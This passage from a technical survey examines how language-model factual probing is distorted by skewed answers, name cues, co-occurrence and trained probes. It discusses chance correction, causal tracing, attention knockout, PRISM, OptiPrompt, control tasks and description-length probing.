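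KAMEL, Kalo and Fichtel's benchmark, widens the range of answers instead of balancing them. Accepting alternative names, such as "USA" for the United States, raised the F1 score of Meta's 2022 model OPT-13b from 16.08% to 17.62%. On the 40 relations that KAMEL shares with LAMA, the same model scored 23.99% on KAMEL and 52.90% on LAMA, so most of the gap remains when the relations match.

KAMEL still contains skewed relations. OPT-13b scored 93.00% on animal breeds because most of the animals are racehorses, for which the answer is "Thoroughbred". It scored 91.58% on continents, where "Antarctica" is again a very common answer. KAMEL's prompts contain up to ten solved examples from the same relation, so the most common answer will often appear in the examples just before the question.

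Balancing also means that the set no longer represents the facts people ask about. Wiland and colleagues started from KAMEL's 234 relations and dropped some because they couldn't balance them. For the standard version, they also removed subjects and answers whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023. A BEAR score therefore describes relatively famous subjects, with rare and common answers counting equally. To estimate accuracy for another population, a researcher could measure accuracy separately for each answer and weight it by how common that answer is in that population, provided the subjects listed under each answer are typical.

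### Baselines and chance correction

Probing studies should report what a model could score without knowing the facts. The simplest baseline is the share of items that have the most common answer. A second is the same model's score with the subject or question removed, which researchers have to measure for each model. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, Holtzman and colleagues found that a small GPT-3 scored 62.2% without the question and 58.5% with it. The next larger version favored the opposite answer and scored 37.8% without the question.

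Chance-corrected accuracy puts the score and the baseline into one number:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The formula assumes that a model has learned a share k of the facts and guesses the rest with success rate b. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)b, and solving for k gives the formula. The table applies it to published averages, using random choice as the baseline for BEAR and the most common answer for the others. All values are percentages.

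| Test | Model | Score | Baseline | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA, all relations | BERT-large | 32.3 | 22.0 | 13 |
| LAMA, one-to-one | BERT-large | 74.5 | 1.8 | 74 |
| LAMA, many-to-many | BERT-large | 24.3 | 22.0 | 3 |
| KAMEL | OPT-13b | 17.6 | 9.7 | 9 |
| BEAR | BERT-large | 19.9 | 4.7 | 16 |
| BEAR | Llama 2 13B | 66.9 | 4.7 | 65 |

BERT-large scores much lower on BEAR than on LAMA before the correction and slightly higher after it. This shows how misleading the raw scores are, but it doesn't mean that BERT-large knows more of BEAR's facts, because the two tests differ in subjects and in the number of options. The KAMEL row is more approximate because it uses F1 scores.

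The correction works on average but can be badly wrong on a particular test. In the earlier example, where seven of the ten birthplaces were London, a model that knew five and otherwise guessed "London" scored between 7 and 10. With a baseline of 70%, its corrected accuracy would range from 0% to 100%, depending on which five it knew. The formula also assumes that the model's guesses are correct as often as the baseline. The answers BERT-base defaults to under LAMA's handwritten prompts are correct much less often than that, so subtracting the 22% for the most common answer probably underestimates what such models know.

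### Averaging over many prompts

Another remedy is to test each fact with many prompts instead of one. For MyriadLAMA, Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba wrote five templates for each of LAMA's 41 relations and had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, which gave 4,100 templates in total. Combined with alternative names for the subjects, these templates produce about 6.5 million prompts for 24,643 subject-relation pairs.

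They measure the bias of a prompt from its content-free answer distribution:

bias level = 1 − H / H_max,

where H is the entropy of the distribution and H_max is the entropy if all answers were equally likely. The level is 0 for a uniform distribution and 1 if one answer has all the probability. For the "N/A" distribution in the birthplace example (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), it is 0.27.

A single template can be far more biased than the average across templates. For the relation between a thing and its kind, "science" has an average probability of 8.30% over all templates, but 52.79% under the template "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements".

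Part of this improvement is arithmetic, since the bias level of an averaged distribution can't exceed the average bias level of the distributions it combines. To compute accuracy, BELIEF picks one prompt at random for each subject-relation pair, scores the model's answers, and repeats this 50,000 times. This makes the final score depend much less on any single wording, but it doesn't correct individual answers, each of which still comes from one biased prompt.

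A researcher who uses many prompts also has to decide what counts as knowing a fact. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B had an average accuracy of 34.27%. It scored 70.99% with the best template for each relation and 87.56% if one correct answer from any prompt was enough. The last figure is a very generous upper limit, because a hundred templates that are each biased toward different answers will produce some correct ones by luck.

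### The probing procedure as a causal graph

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, give a theoretical reason for averaging. They draw the probing procedure as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The goal is to measure the model's effect on the score, but backdoor paths, which run through a common cause, also link the two. They identify three such paths, shown here in simplified form.

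| Bias | Backdoor path | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt preference | model ← training text ← language habits → prompt → score | BERT-large scored from 3.90% to 65.44% on which languages people speak, depending on the prompt |
| Instance verbalization | model ← training text ← language habits → names in the test items → score | BERT-large named Washington as the capital of "the U.S." and Chicago as the capital of "America" |
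| Sample disparity | model ← training text ← source of the text → source of the test facts → test items → score | Further training on LAMA's Wikipedia sentences raised GPT-2 medium from 22.60% to 33.12% |

They propose one joint adjustment for all three paths, since each path passes through either the prompt p or the worded test items x. For a model m and a relation r, the adjusted result is

P(E | do(M = m), R = r) = Σ_p Σ_x P(p, x) × P(E | m, r, p, x),

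where E is performance and "do" means setting the model to m without changing anything else. In practice, they sample several prompts and several names for each fact, treat them as equally likely, and average the results.

To test the adjustment, they ranked eight models on 1,000 random subsets of 20 relations. The most common complete ranking appeared in 5.5% of runs when they drew one prompt and one set of names at random for each run, in 25.5% with LAMA's original wording, and in 68.5% with the adjustment.

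Averaging over more prompts was bound to make the rankings more stable, whether or not they were correct. The adjustment is less convincing for sample disparity than for the other two biases, because rewording a fact from Wikipedia doesn't change where it came from, and a model trained on Wikipedia keeps its advantage. That advantage is a bias for someone comparing network designs, but someone who wants to know which facts a finished model has stored should count facts it learned from Wikipedia like any others.

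### Practice in 2025 and 2026

No single correction has become standard. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, sets the scoring rule for each test individually. In its comparison, mutual information scoring gave the highest accuracy for 66.7% of models on one test and for none on another. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses mutual information scoring for three tests, including OpenBookQA, and adjusts for answer length on five others, including ARC-Easy.

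This is reasonable because the tests behave so differently, but it lets researchers choose whichever rule makes a model look best. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) found that the choice of scoring method changes the results, so researchers should choose the rule before they see the scores, or report results under several rules.

Newer work also disagrees about whether to remove the prior. *RBCorr* (2026) proposes another correction and compares it with content-free calibration. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* leaves the prior in place and relies on its stricter yes-or-no score, which remains informative even if calibration could have removed the bias. That score also needs only the model's written answers, so researchers can compute it for closed models whose probabilities are unavailable.

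## Correct answers without recall, and their effect on where facts seem to be stored

Guesses that vary with the subject, such as Italy for anyone with an Italian-sounding name, can earn points even on a balanced test. They also distort research on where models store facts. Researchers usually collect questions a model answers correctly and trace how it computes the answers. If some of those answers were guesses, the trace reflects a mixture of recall and guessing.

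### Four ways to complete a sentence

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use the example of the Swedish children's author Astrid Lindgren. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored her birthplace, or it may only have assumed that someone with a Swedish-sounding name comes from Sweden. They separate four scenarios by asking three questions in order:

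1. Is the model completing a fact at all? If not, this is generic language modeling.
2. Does it give the same answer when the prompt has a different wording? If not, this is guesswork.
3. Does the answer rest on surface cues in the prompt? If so, this is heuristics recall. If not, it is exact fact recall.

The table gives examples from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Scenario | Prompt | Model's answer | Correct answer |
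|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modeling | Nara also enjoyed success in | the | none |
| Guesswork | Joseph Clay was originally from | Ohio | Philadelphia |
| Heuristics recall | Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of | Ukraine | none (invented person) |
| Exact fact recall | Thomas Ong is a citizen of | Singapore | Singapore |

### Surface cues that give the answer away

The simplest cue is lexical overlap, where the subject's name contains the answer, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) found that 12% of the facts it used from LAMA had this flaw, including 81% of those about manufacturers.

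Personal names give subtler hints. BERT-base correctly predicted French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it predicted Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. To filter out questions where the name hints at the correct answer, Poerner and colleagues had BERT complete sentences like "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", once for each part of the name. They deleted a question if its correct answer was among BERT's top three predictions for either part. This removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality. They call the benchmark that remains after both filters LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

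The filters used to make LAMA-UHN may also have removed facts that BERT had learned, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that BERT's correct answers were guesses. A variant of BERT-base helps to settle this. It replaces the subject's name with a vector, learned from Wikipedia, that identifies the person or thing. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over relations.

| Test set | BERT-base | BERT-large | BERT-base with vectors instead of names |
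|---|---|---|---|
| Original LAMA facts | 29.2 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| Without lexical overlap | 22.3 | 24.6 | 29.2 |
| LAMA-UHN | 20.2 | 23.0 | 28.2 |

The variant without access to the names loses just 0.9 points, so the remaining questions are only slightly harder for a model without that cue. Most of the nine points BERT-base loses therefore probably came from the names.

A third cue is co-occurrence, meaning how often the subject and a possible answer appear in the same texts. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a hypothetical model that outputs Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Canada" appears more often with "Toronto" than with "Ottawa". The errors they found in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, look similar. For example, GPT-J's answer for the owner of Bell Labs was Google, whereas LAMA's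 answer is Nokia. In GPT-J's training text, 5,167 documents mention Bell Labs with Google, and 1,744 mention it with Nokia.

Kang and Choi also tested a rule that picks the answer that appears in the most documents with the subject. When they limited the options to the relation's possible answers, the rule got about 60% of LAMA's facts right, as many as GPT-J. Its answers vary with the subject, unlike those of a rule that always answers "London", but it doesn't take the relation into account, so it would give the same city for where someone was born and where they died.

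In 38% of GPT-J's errors, its answer co-occurred with the subject more often than the correct answer did. This share rose to 95% for facts whose subject and object hardly ever appear together. The rise is less informative than it looks, because almost any wrong answer will co-occur with the subject more often than a correct answer that hardly ever does. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also less accurate on rare pairs, but Kang and Choi had to count co-occurrences in GPT-J's training text because those models' training texts are unpublished.

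These results are correlations, and a model might do well on frequent pairs because it has read the fact itself many times. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to isolate the causal effect without retraining any models. They added prompts that call for the same type of answer but express a different relation, such as "[X] was constructed outside of [Y]" for "[X] is located in [Y]". Then they compared how often BERT chose the object that appears most often with the subject and how often it chose the second most frequent one, adjusting for how frequent each pair is.

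Co-occurring with the subject more often than any other object did raised an object's chance of being BERT-base's answer by 18.5 percentage points. Co-occurring most often with the prompt, a form of prompt bias, raised it by 12.4 points, and the exact sentence appearing in the training text raised it by only 3.0. BERT-large had similar figures (19.8, 9.3 and 4.1). The method assumes that the team measured every factor that influences both co-occurrence and the model's answer, which nobody can test. The 18.5 points may also include some real knowledge, since the object that co-occurs most often with the subject is often the right answer to an ordinary prompt.

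### How causal tracing locates a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a method for finding which activations matter for a particular answer. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally. The researcher saves all its activations and the probability P(o) of the correct answer o, "Seattle".
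2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" falls to P\*(o).
3. In the restored run, the subject is still noisy, but the researcher puts back one saved activation h, at one token and one layer. The rest of the computation proceeds from there and gives a probability P\*,h(o).

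The method then compares two differences:

total effect = P(o) − P\*(o)

indirect effect of h = P\*,h(o) − P\*(o)

If restoring a single activation brings back much of the lost probability, that activation carries information the answer depends on. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where that information is.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring one activation at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss. When they restored the MLP and attention updates separately in runs of ten layers, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points at that token and attention only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them when the model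 reaches the end of the subject's name. A second important site, in late layers at the prompt's last token, was less surprising because the model produces its answer there.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information moves through the model. They used attention knockout, which stops the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens over a few consecutive layers. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%, and blocking attention to the other tokens reduced it by 35% to 45%. They propose that early MLPs gather facts about the subject at its last token, information about the relation then reaches the end of the prompt, and attention extracts the requested fact.

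Both studies include only correct answers and treat them as recalled, but Meng and colleagues' examples suggest that some are not. For one musician, no part of the name was decisive, and GPT-2 XL's answer, the piano, seemed to be a guess based on the word "performing" in the prompt.

### An audit of the CounterFact items

Meng and colleagues took their facts from CounterFact, a dataset they had built for testing edits to a model's knowledge. Saynova and colleagues audited the 1,209 CounterFact items that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which underlie both results. Their filters flagged 510 items that the model may have completed using heuristics: 335 for prompt bias, 155 for personal names and 20 for both. They also found 365 items about subjects with fewer than 1,000 Wikipedia page views, which they considered too obscure for the model to have memorized. The two groups overlap (see table).

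| Subject's page views | Flagged as possible heuristic | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 | 172 | 193 | 365 |
| Above 1,000 | 338 | 478 | 816 |
| No figure | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| All items | 510 | 699 | 1,209 |

That leaves about 478 items, or 40%, as likely exact recall. The true number could be higher, because a flag shows only that a shortcut was available. The prompt filter replaces the subject with a word like "He" or "It" and flags the item if the model's original answer is still among the top ten. It could easily flag an item about someone born in London even if the model has stored that fact. The name filter also uses the top ten answers, and it flagged the great majority of the personal names it could check.

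The number could also be lower. CounterFact has only one prompt per fact, so the audit couldn't check whether answers were stable across different prompts, and some of the 478 may be lucky guesses.

Some items are faulty. Meng and colleagues let GPT-2 XL continue each prompt until it reached the answer, and the added words sometimes gave the answer away, as in "professionally plays the sport of ice" (hockey). Eight prompts contain "not", including one in which a medical association's expertise is not in the field of "medicine", which the dataset lists as the correct answer. For 22 items, adding noise to the subject made the answer more likely, so the model can't have needed the subject's name to produce it.

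### How PRISM separates the scenarios

The audit shows that the sample was mixed, but not that the conclusion about middle layers was wrong. To test that conclusion, Saynova and colleagues built separate datasets for each scenario. Their method, PRISM, produces different items for each model because models differ in what they have memorized and which shortcuts they use. It covers seven relations, such as place of birth and country of citizenship, with at least five templates for each, and considers a model's top three answers to every prompt.

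- **Generic language modeling:** The prompts are Wikipedia sentences, cut off before an ordinary lowercase word.
- **Guesswork:** The subjects are real but have fewer than 1,000 page views, and the answer appears for only one of the templates.
- **Heuristics recall:** The subjects are invented, with names from an online name generator, so the model can't have memorized anything about them. The same answer must appear for at least five templates, and exactly one kind of cue must explain it.
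- **Exact fact recall:** The subjects have more than 1,000 page views. The answer must be correct, appear for at least five templates and trigger none of the filters.

For GPT-2 XL, this gave 1,000 generic prompts, 3,282 guesses, 8,352 cases of heuristics recall and 1,322 of exact recall. The exact-recall prompts cover only 191 different facts, so most of them repeat a fact that another prompt already covers.

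### What the two methods find in each scenario

Causal tracing results differed by scenario. Saynova and colleagues divided each indirect effect by the total effect to measure the share of lost probability that an activation restores. With exact recall, this share peaked clearly in the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token, as in the original study. Guesswork and generic language modeling depended mainly on late layers at the last token of the prompt. With heuristics recall, no position was decisive, though the subject's last token mattered somewhat more than in generic language modeling.

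They then traced a mixture of 330 cases of exact recall, 340 of heuristics recall and 330 guesses. The middle-layer peak reappeared, although 67% of the sample was not exact recall. A peak in the average doesn't show that most answers in a sample came from exact recall, because a minority of the items can produce it. For example, if restoring an activation recovers 45% of the lost probability in a third of the items and nothing in the rest, the average is 15%, which still looks like a peak if the average is near zero at all other positions.

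Attention knockout gave the following approximate reductions in the probability of GPT-2 XL's answer.

| Sample | Blocking the subject | Blocking the other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics recall | almost none | 20% |
| Generic language modeling | 7% | 50% |
| CounterFact (Geva and colleagues) | up to 60% | 35% to 45% |

The CounterFact figure for the subject lies between those for exact recall and guesswork, as it would if the sample contained both. The results therefore support the earlier account of how a subject's information reaches the answer, and the effect is stronger when the sample contains less guesswork. The other tokens seem to matter less for exact recall than they appeared to in the CounterFact results.

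The heuristics result is harder to explain. An answer that depends on a Korean-sounding name should become less likely when the last token can't attend to that name. The probability of name-based answers fell only slightly, and the probability of answers based on prompt bias rose, so the average for the whole set hides two opposite effects. Saynova and colleagues suggest that late MLPs at the last token produce these answers. Information about the name might also reach the last token through the words in between, since this test doesn't block that route.

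A small neural network trained on the causal tracing results correctly identified the scenario of 72% to 78% of new items, depending on the model, compared with 25% expected by chance. This confirms that the tracing results differ between scenarios, but the classifier makes too many errors to show that a particular answer was recalled.

### Weak points in the separation

Page views are an imperfect proxy for memorization. They measure how many people looked up a subject in 2019, which may not match how often it appears in a model's training text, and facts about a famous subject can be obscure. Saynova and colleagues set the thresholds of 1,000 views and five templates by hand. They expect that small changes would make little difference, but don't report testing this.

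The filters also miss some cues. With invented subjects, GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 stable answers that triggered no filter, such as "philosophy" for the field of "Nina Schopenhauer". Since the model can't have known anything about these subjects, the filters missed at least one cue in roughly 17% of the cases (1,771 of the 10,123 in which they detected one cue or none). The exact-recall set relies on the same filters, and some of its published examples are doubtful. Ong is a common surname in Singapore, and the musical style Shibuya-kei, which GPT-2 XL correctly placed in Japan, is named after a district of Tokyo.

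A more serious problem is that the datasets differ in their subjects as well as the scenario. Exact recall always involves fairly well-known subjects, guesswork involves obscure ones, and heuristics recall involves people and things that don't exist. Some of the differences in the traces could therefore reflect how familiar the name is to the model. PRISM has no cases where a model uses a shortcut for a famous subject, which would be needed to separate the effect of familiarity from that of the scenario.

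Saynova and colleagues also found that the last token had larger effects when they traced only low-probability answers than when they traced high-probability ones. Either their stability test doesn't fully capture confidence, or models process uncertain answers differently even within a scenario.

### Evidence from newer models

PRISM covers GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2, which gave very similar results in causal tracing. No one seems to have published a repeat of the four-way comparison on newer models, but several groups have repeated the original localization experiment.

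In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models. Early MLPs at the subject's last token were important in most GPT and Llama models, while early attention layers also had large effects in Qwen 2.5 models and in DeepSeek models built on them. They conclude that Qwen models recall facts more through attention. But in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, disabling the most important attention layers reduced the restored effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for the MLPs. They argue that information can bypass a disabled attention layer, and a stronger intervention did support their conclusion.

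*Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports the same two sites as Meng and colleagues in every language model it tested. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also finds them in LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It reports that localization tends to be sharper for facts the model is confident about, which fits the PRISM results. But a mixed sample can produce the same peak, so finding it again doesn't show that the new samples contain only recalled facts. For example, Choe and colleagues used 100 correctly answered CounterFact items per model, without separating them by scenario.

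The most relevant newer evidence comes from wrong answers. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 facts from Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed the error as an association with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago would be one example. Llama 3 made 1,406 such errors and 7,381 that depended less on the subject.

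The associated errors took almost the same path through the network as correct answers. The similarity in the attention step is partly circular, since Cheang and colleagues had used attention to pick out these errors. But disturbing the activations at the subject and at the last token also had similar effects on the associated errors and correct answers. Methods for detecting errors from Llama 3's internal states scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on the associated errors and between 0.86 and 0.93 on the other errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

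An association that gives a wrong answer to one question can give a right answer to another. The link between Obama and Chicago would produce a correct answer to a question about where he began his political career, even if the model had stored nothing about his career. PRISM's filters would probably miss such an answer, because they check for lexical overlap, names and prompt bias but not for co-occurrence. Page views wouldn't help either, since associated errors in Cheang and colleagues' data made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and only 1% for the least popular. A peak in the middle layers is therefore good evidence that a model is using something it has learned about the subject, but weaker evidence that it has stored the particular fact in the question.

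## Trained probes that learn the dataset instead of reading the model

Like the language model, a trained probe can guess answers. Researchers train it on hundreds of known facts, and if the test facts come from the same source, patterns in the training answers will often hold for the test answers too. The probe can then score well on facts that the model has never stored.

### OptiPrompt's extra facts

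Inside a model, a prompt is a list of vectors, one per token. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) introduced OptiPrompt, which starts with the vectors of LAMA's handwritten prompt and adjusts them to make the correct answers to 800 training facts per relation as likely as possible. BERT's parameters stay fixed, and the adjusted vectors no longer need to match any real words. With BERT-base, OptiPrompt scored 48.6% on LAMA, 6.4 points more than the best earlier method (AutoPrompt) and 17.5 points more than the handwritten prompts.

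Counting those 6.4 points as newly discovered knowledge assumes that the training facts carry no information about the test facts. The two sets share no facts, and learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born.

Zhong and colleagues tested this assumption by fitting two simple classifiers to the training facts, without any language model. One always gives the relation's most common training answer, and it scored 17.3% on LAMA. The other, naive Bayes, also uses the words in the subject's name. It picks the answer o with the highest

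score(o) = P(o | r) × P(o | w₁) × P(o | w₂) × …,

where r is the relation and w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of the name. It scored 24.6%. On questions about manufacturers, the names raised accuracy from 8.9% to 62.0%, because the classifier learns that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. On questions about membership, they raised it from 2.2% to 59.6%, apparently because subjects with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA.

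### A network that has read nothing

Zhong and colleagues tested whether tuned prompts exploit these patterns by repeating the tuning on a network with BERT's design but random parameters. This network was not pretrained on text, so its correct answers can come only from the training facts. The table shows accuracy in percent on a slightly reduced version of LAMA.

| Method | Trained BERT-base | Random network |
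|---|---|---|
| AutoPrompt | 44.6 | 0.0 |
| OptiPrompt | 50.8 | 19.9 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 51.9 | 19.8 |

Nearly all of OptiPrompt's correct answers on the random network were the relation's most common training answer. This is consistent with the large share of OptiPrompt's LAMA score that can come from the answers it predicts most often. Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 would not give the share of facts BERT has stored, because BERT may also have stored some of the facts that the random network gets right.

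A method can score zero on a random network and still learn from the training facts, as AutoPrompt does. On the trained BERT, its prompts for six relations produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. Its prompt for the position a person held produced "bishop" for every subject. When Zhong and colleagues randomized only BERT's token vectors, AutoPrompt still got 57.5% of the continent questions right by producing the most common answer. It scored zero only when every parameter was random, presumably because searching for a prompt is harder there.

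Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact is easy if naive Bayes predicts it, or if BERT does after fine-tuning from random parameters or random token vectors. All other facts are hard.

| Facts | Handwritten | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (10,546) | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard (23,493) | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| All (34,039) | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |

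AutoPrompt beats handwritten prompts by 26.7 points on easy facts but by only 2.4 on hard ones, so most of its apparent gain in knowledge is on facts that can be predicted from the training data. OptiPrompt's lead over AutoPrompt is more even, at 7.4 points on easy facts and 6.3 on hard ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that OptiPrompt is better both at learning from the training data and at extracting facts from BERT.

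The second half of that conclusion is plausible, but the split can't prove it. A hard fact is only one that three particular classifiers failed to predict, and OptiPrompt may have found patterns they missed. Some of its gain over the handwritten prompts also comes from repairing ungrammatical ones such as "x is y citizen", where accuracy on hard facts rose from 0.0% to 39.0%. The easy label also doesn't mean that BERT lacks the fact, since BERT got 41.5% of the easy facts right with the handwritten prompts, which used no training data.

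### Control tasks and selectivity

Researchers had already encountered this problem with probes for grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech off the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. To see how much a probe could learn by itself, they also trained probes on a control task that assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same in every sentence.

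| Word | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| "bark" in "dogs bark" | verb | adjective |
| "bark" in "the bark of an oak" | noun | adjective |
| "dogs" in "dogs bark" | noun | verb |

ELMo can't have learned that "bark" is an adjective, so a probe that gets this right must have memorized it. Selectivity compares the two tasks:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

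Suppose a small probe gets 90% of the real tags and 40% of the control tags right, which gives it a selectivity of 50 points. A larger probe that scores 92% and 87% has a selectivity of 5 points, so its higher accuracy on the real tags is weaker evidence about the activations.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on control tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed its accuracy on real tags.

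Layers can also rank differently on selectivity than on accuracy. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe that has memorized each word's usual tag.

### What random labels miss

For factual probes, high selectivity is weaker evidence that the activations encode the property than Barez and colleagues suggest. A probe can solve a control task only for items it has seen in training, and a good factual test uses new subjects. If every subject has a random answer, the probe can do no better on new subjects than give the most common answer. Selectivity then corrects for common answers but not for clues in names, because the random assignment also breaks the link between "Chevrolet" in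 a name and the answer. The naive Bayes classifier would have a selectivity of about 7 points on LAMA and about 53 on manufacturers, although it uses no language model. Randomizing the network instead of the answers, as Zhong and colleagues did, preserves the link between names and answers.

A better control task shuffles labels only among items that share the suspected clue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control for probes that predict whether copying activations from a model's written reasoning into another run will restore a correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The study shuffles labels within each position, so the control probe can use only position. The real probes' AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores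 higher than a randomly chosen negative one, exceeded the control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to how control tasks are built. These tasks give each word a random tag that stays the same in every sentence, which removes the ambiguity of real language, where "bark" can be a noun or a verb. The best solution is therefore a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Choosing probes for high selectivity favors probes that memorize badly, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language.

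They also reject the distinction between a probe that learns the task and one that reads the activations. In their account, probing estimates the mutual information between the labels T and the activations R,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

which is how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the labels. Any probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. To measure what a model contributes, they subtract the information that remains after a control function c has removed the sentence context:

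gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)).

In 11 languages, BERT's activations gave at most 12% more information about grammatical relations than word vectors that ignore context.

This is a sound way to measure information, but information is the wrong measure of knowledge. Pimentel and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about the labels as the sentence does. For facts, this means that activations that preserve only the name "Dante" are enough for a perfect probe, because the probe could look up his birthplace in a table it had learned. A test of the model's knowledge has to measure how easily a probe can extract the answer, and Pimentel and colleagues recommend that researchers define ease of extraction more carefully.

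Control tasks are also harder to interpret for tuned prompts. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags, although another test in the paper had suggested that it was the most selective method. The paper questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels, because the language model does much of the computation with a tuned prompt and may help learn those labels.

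### How compactly a probe can describe the labels

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers one way to measure how easily labels can be extracted from activations. In its setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels follow a clear pattern in the activations, her message can be short.

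Their online code sends the labels in blocks:

1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Alice and Bob train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They repeat the last two steps until Bob has all the labels.

The total length is

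L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label),

where the sum runs over all labels after the first block. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels and the first 10 cost one bit each. If the probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 90 cost 0.15 bits each, and the total is about 24 bits instead of 100. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well produces a longer message, even if its final accuracy is high. Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which counts the cost of sending the probe's parameters and gives similar results.

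On ELMo's first layer, a neural probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random control tags. With the variational code, the description length was 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the control tags. On the word-vector layer below, accuracy was higher for the control tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%), but the control tags still had a longer description length (267 kilobits compared with 163). Description length was also much more stable than accuracy across probe sizes and random seeds.

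For facts, description length has a weakness that these experiments don't address. It penalizes memorizing, but a pattern in the dataset can be easy to learn. A probe needs only a few examples to learn that the most common continent in the dataset is "Antarctica", which shortens the message whether or not the model knows any geography. A short message is therefore evidence of knowledge only if it is shorter than one based on the answer distribution and the subjects' names alone.

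### Holding out subjects, answers or relations

The choice of which facts to keep out of the training set determines what a probe can exploit.

| Absent from training | What this rules out | What the probe can still use |
|---|---|---|
| The test subjects | Memorized answers for those subjects | Common answers and patterns in names |
| The test answers | A learned preference for those answers | Answers contained in the subject's name |
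| The whole relation | Patterns specific to that relation | Surface features shared across relations |

Holding out subjects is the weakest of these splits. For example, a naive Bayes classifier trained on LAMA's prompt-tuning data predicts nearly a quarter of the test facts, even though none of them appear in that data.

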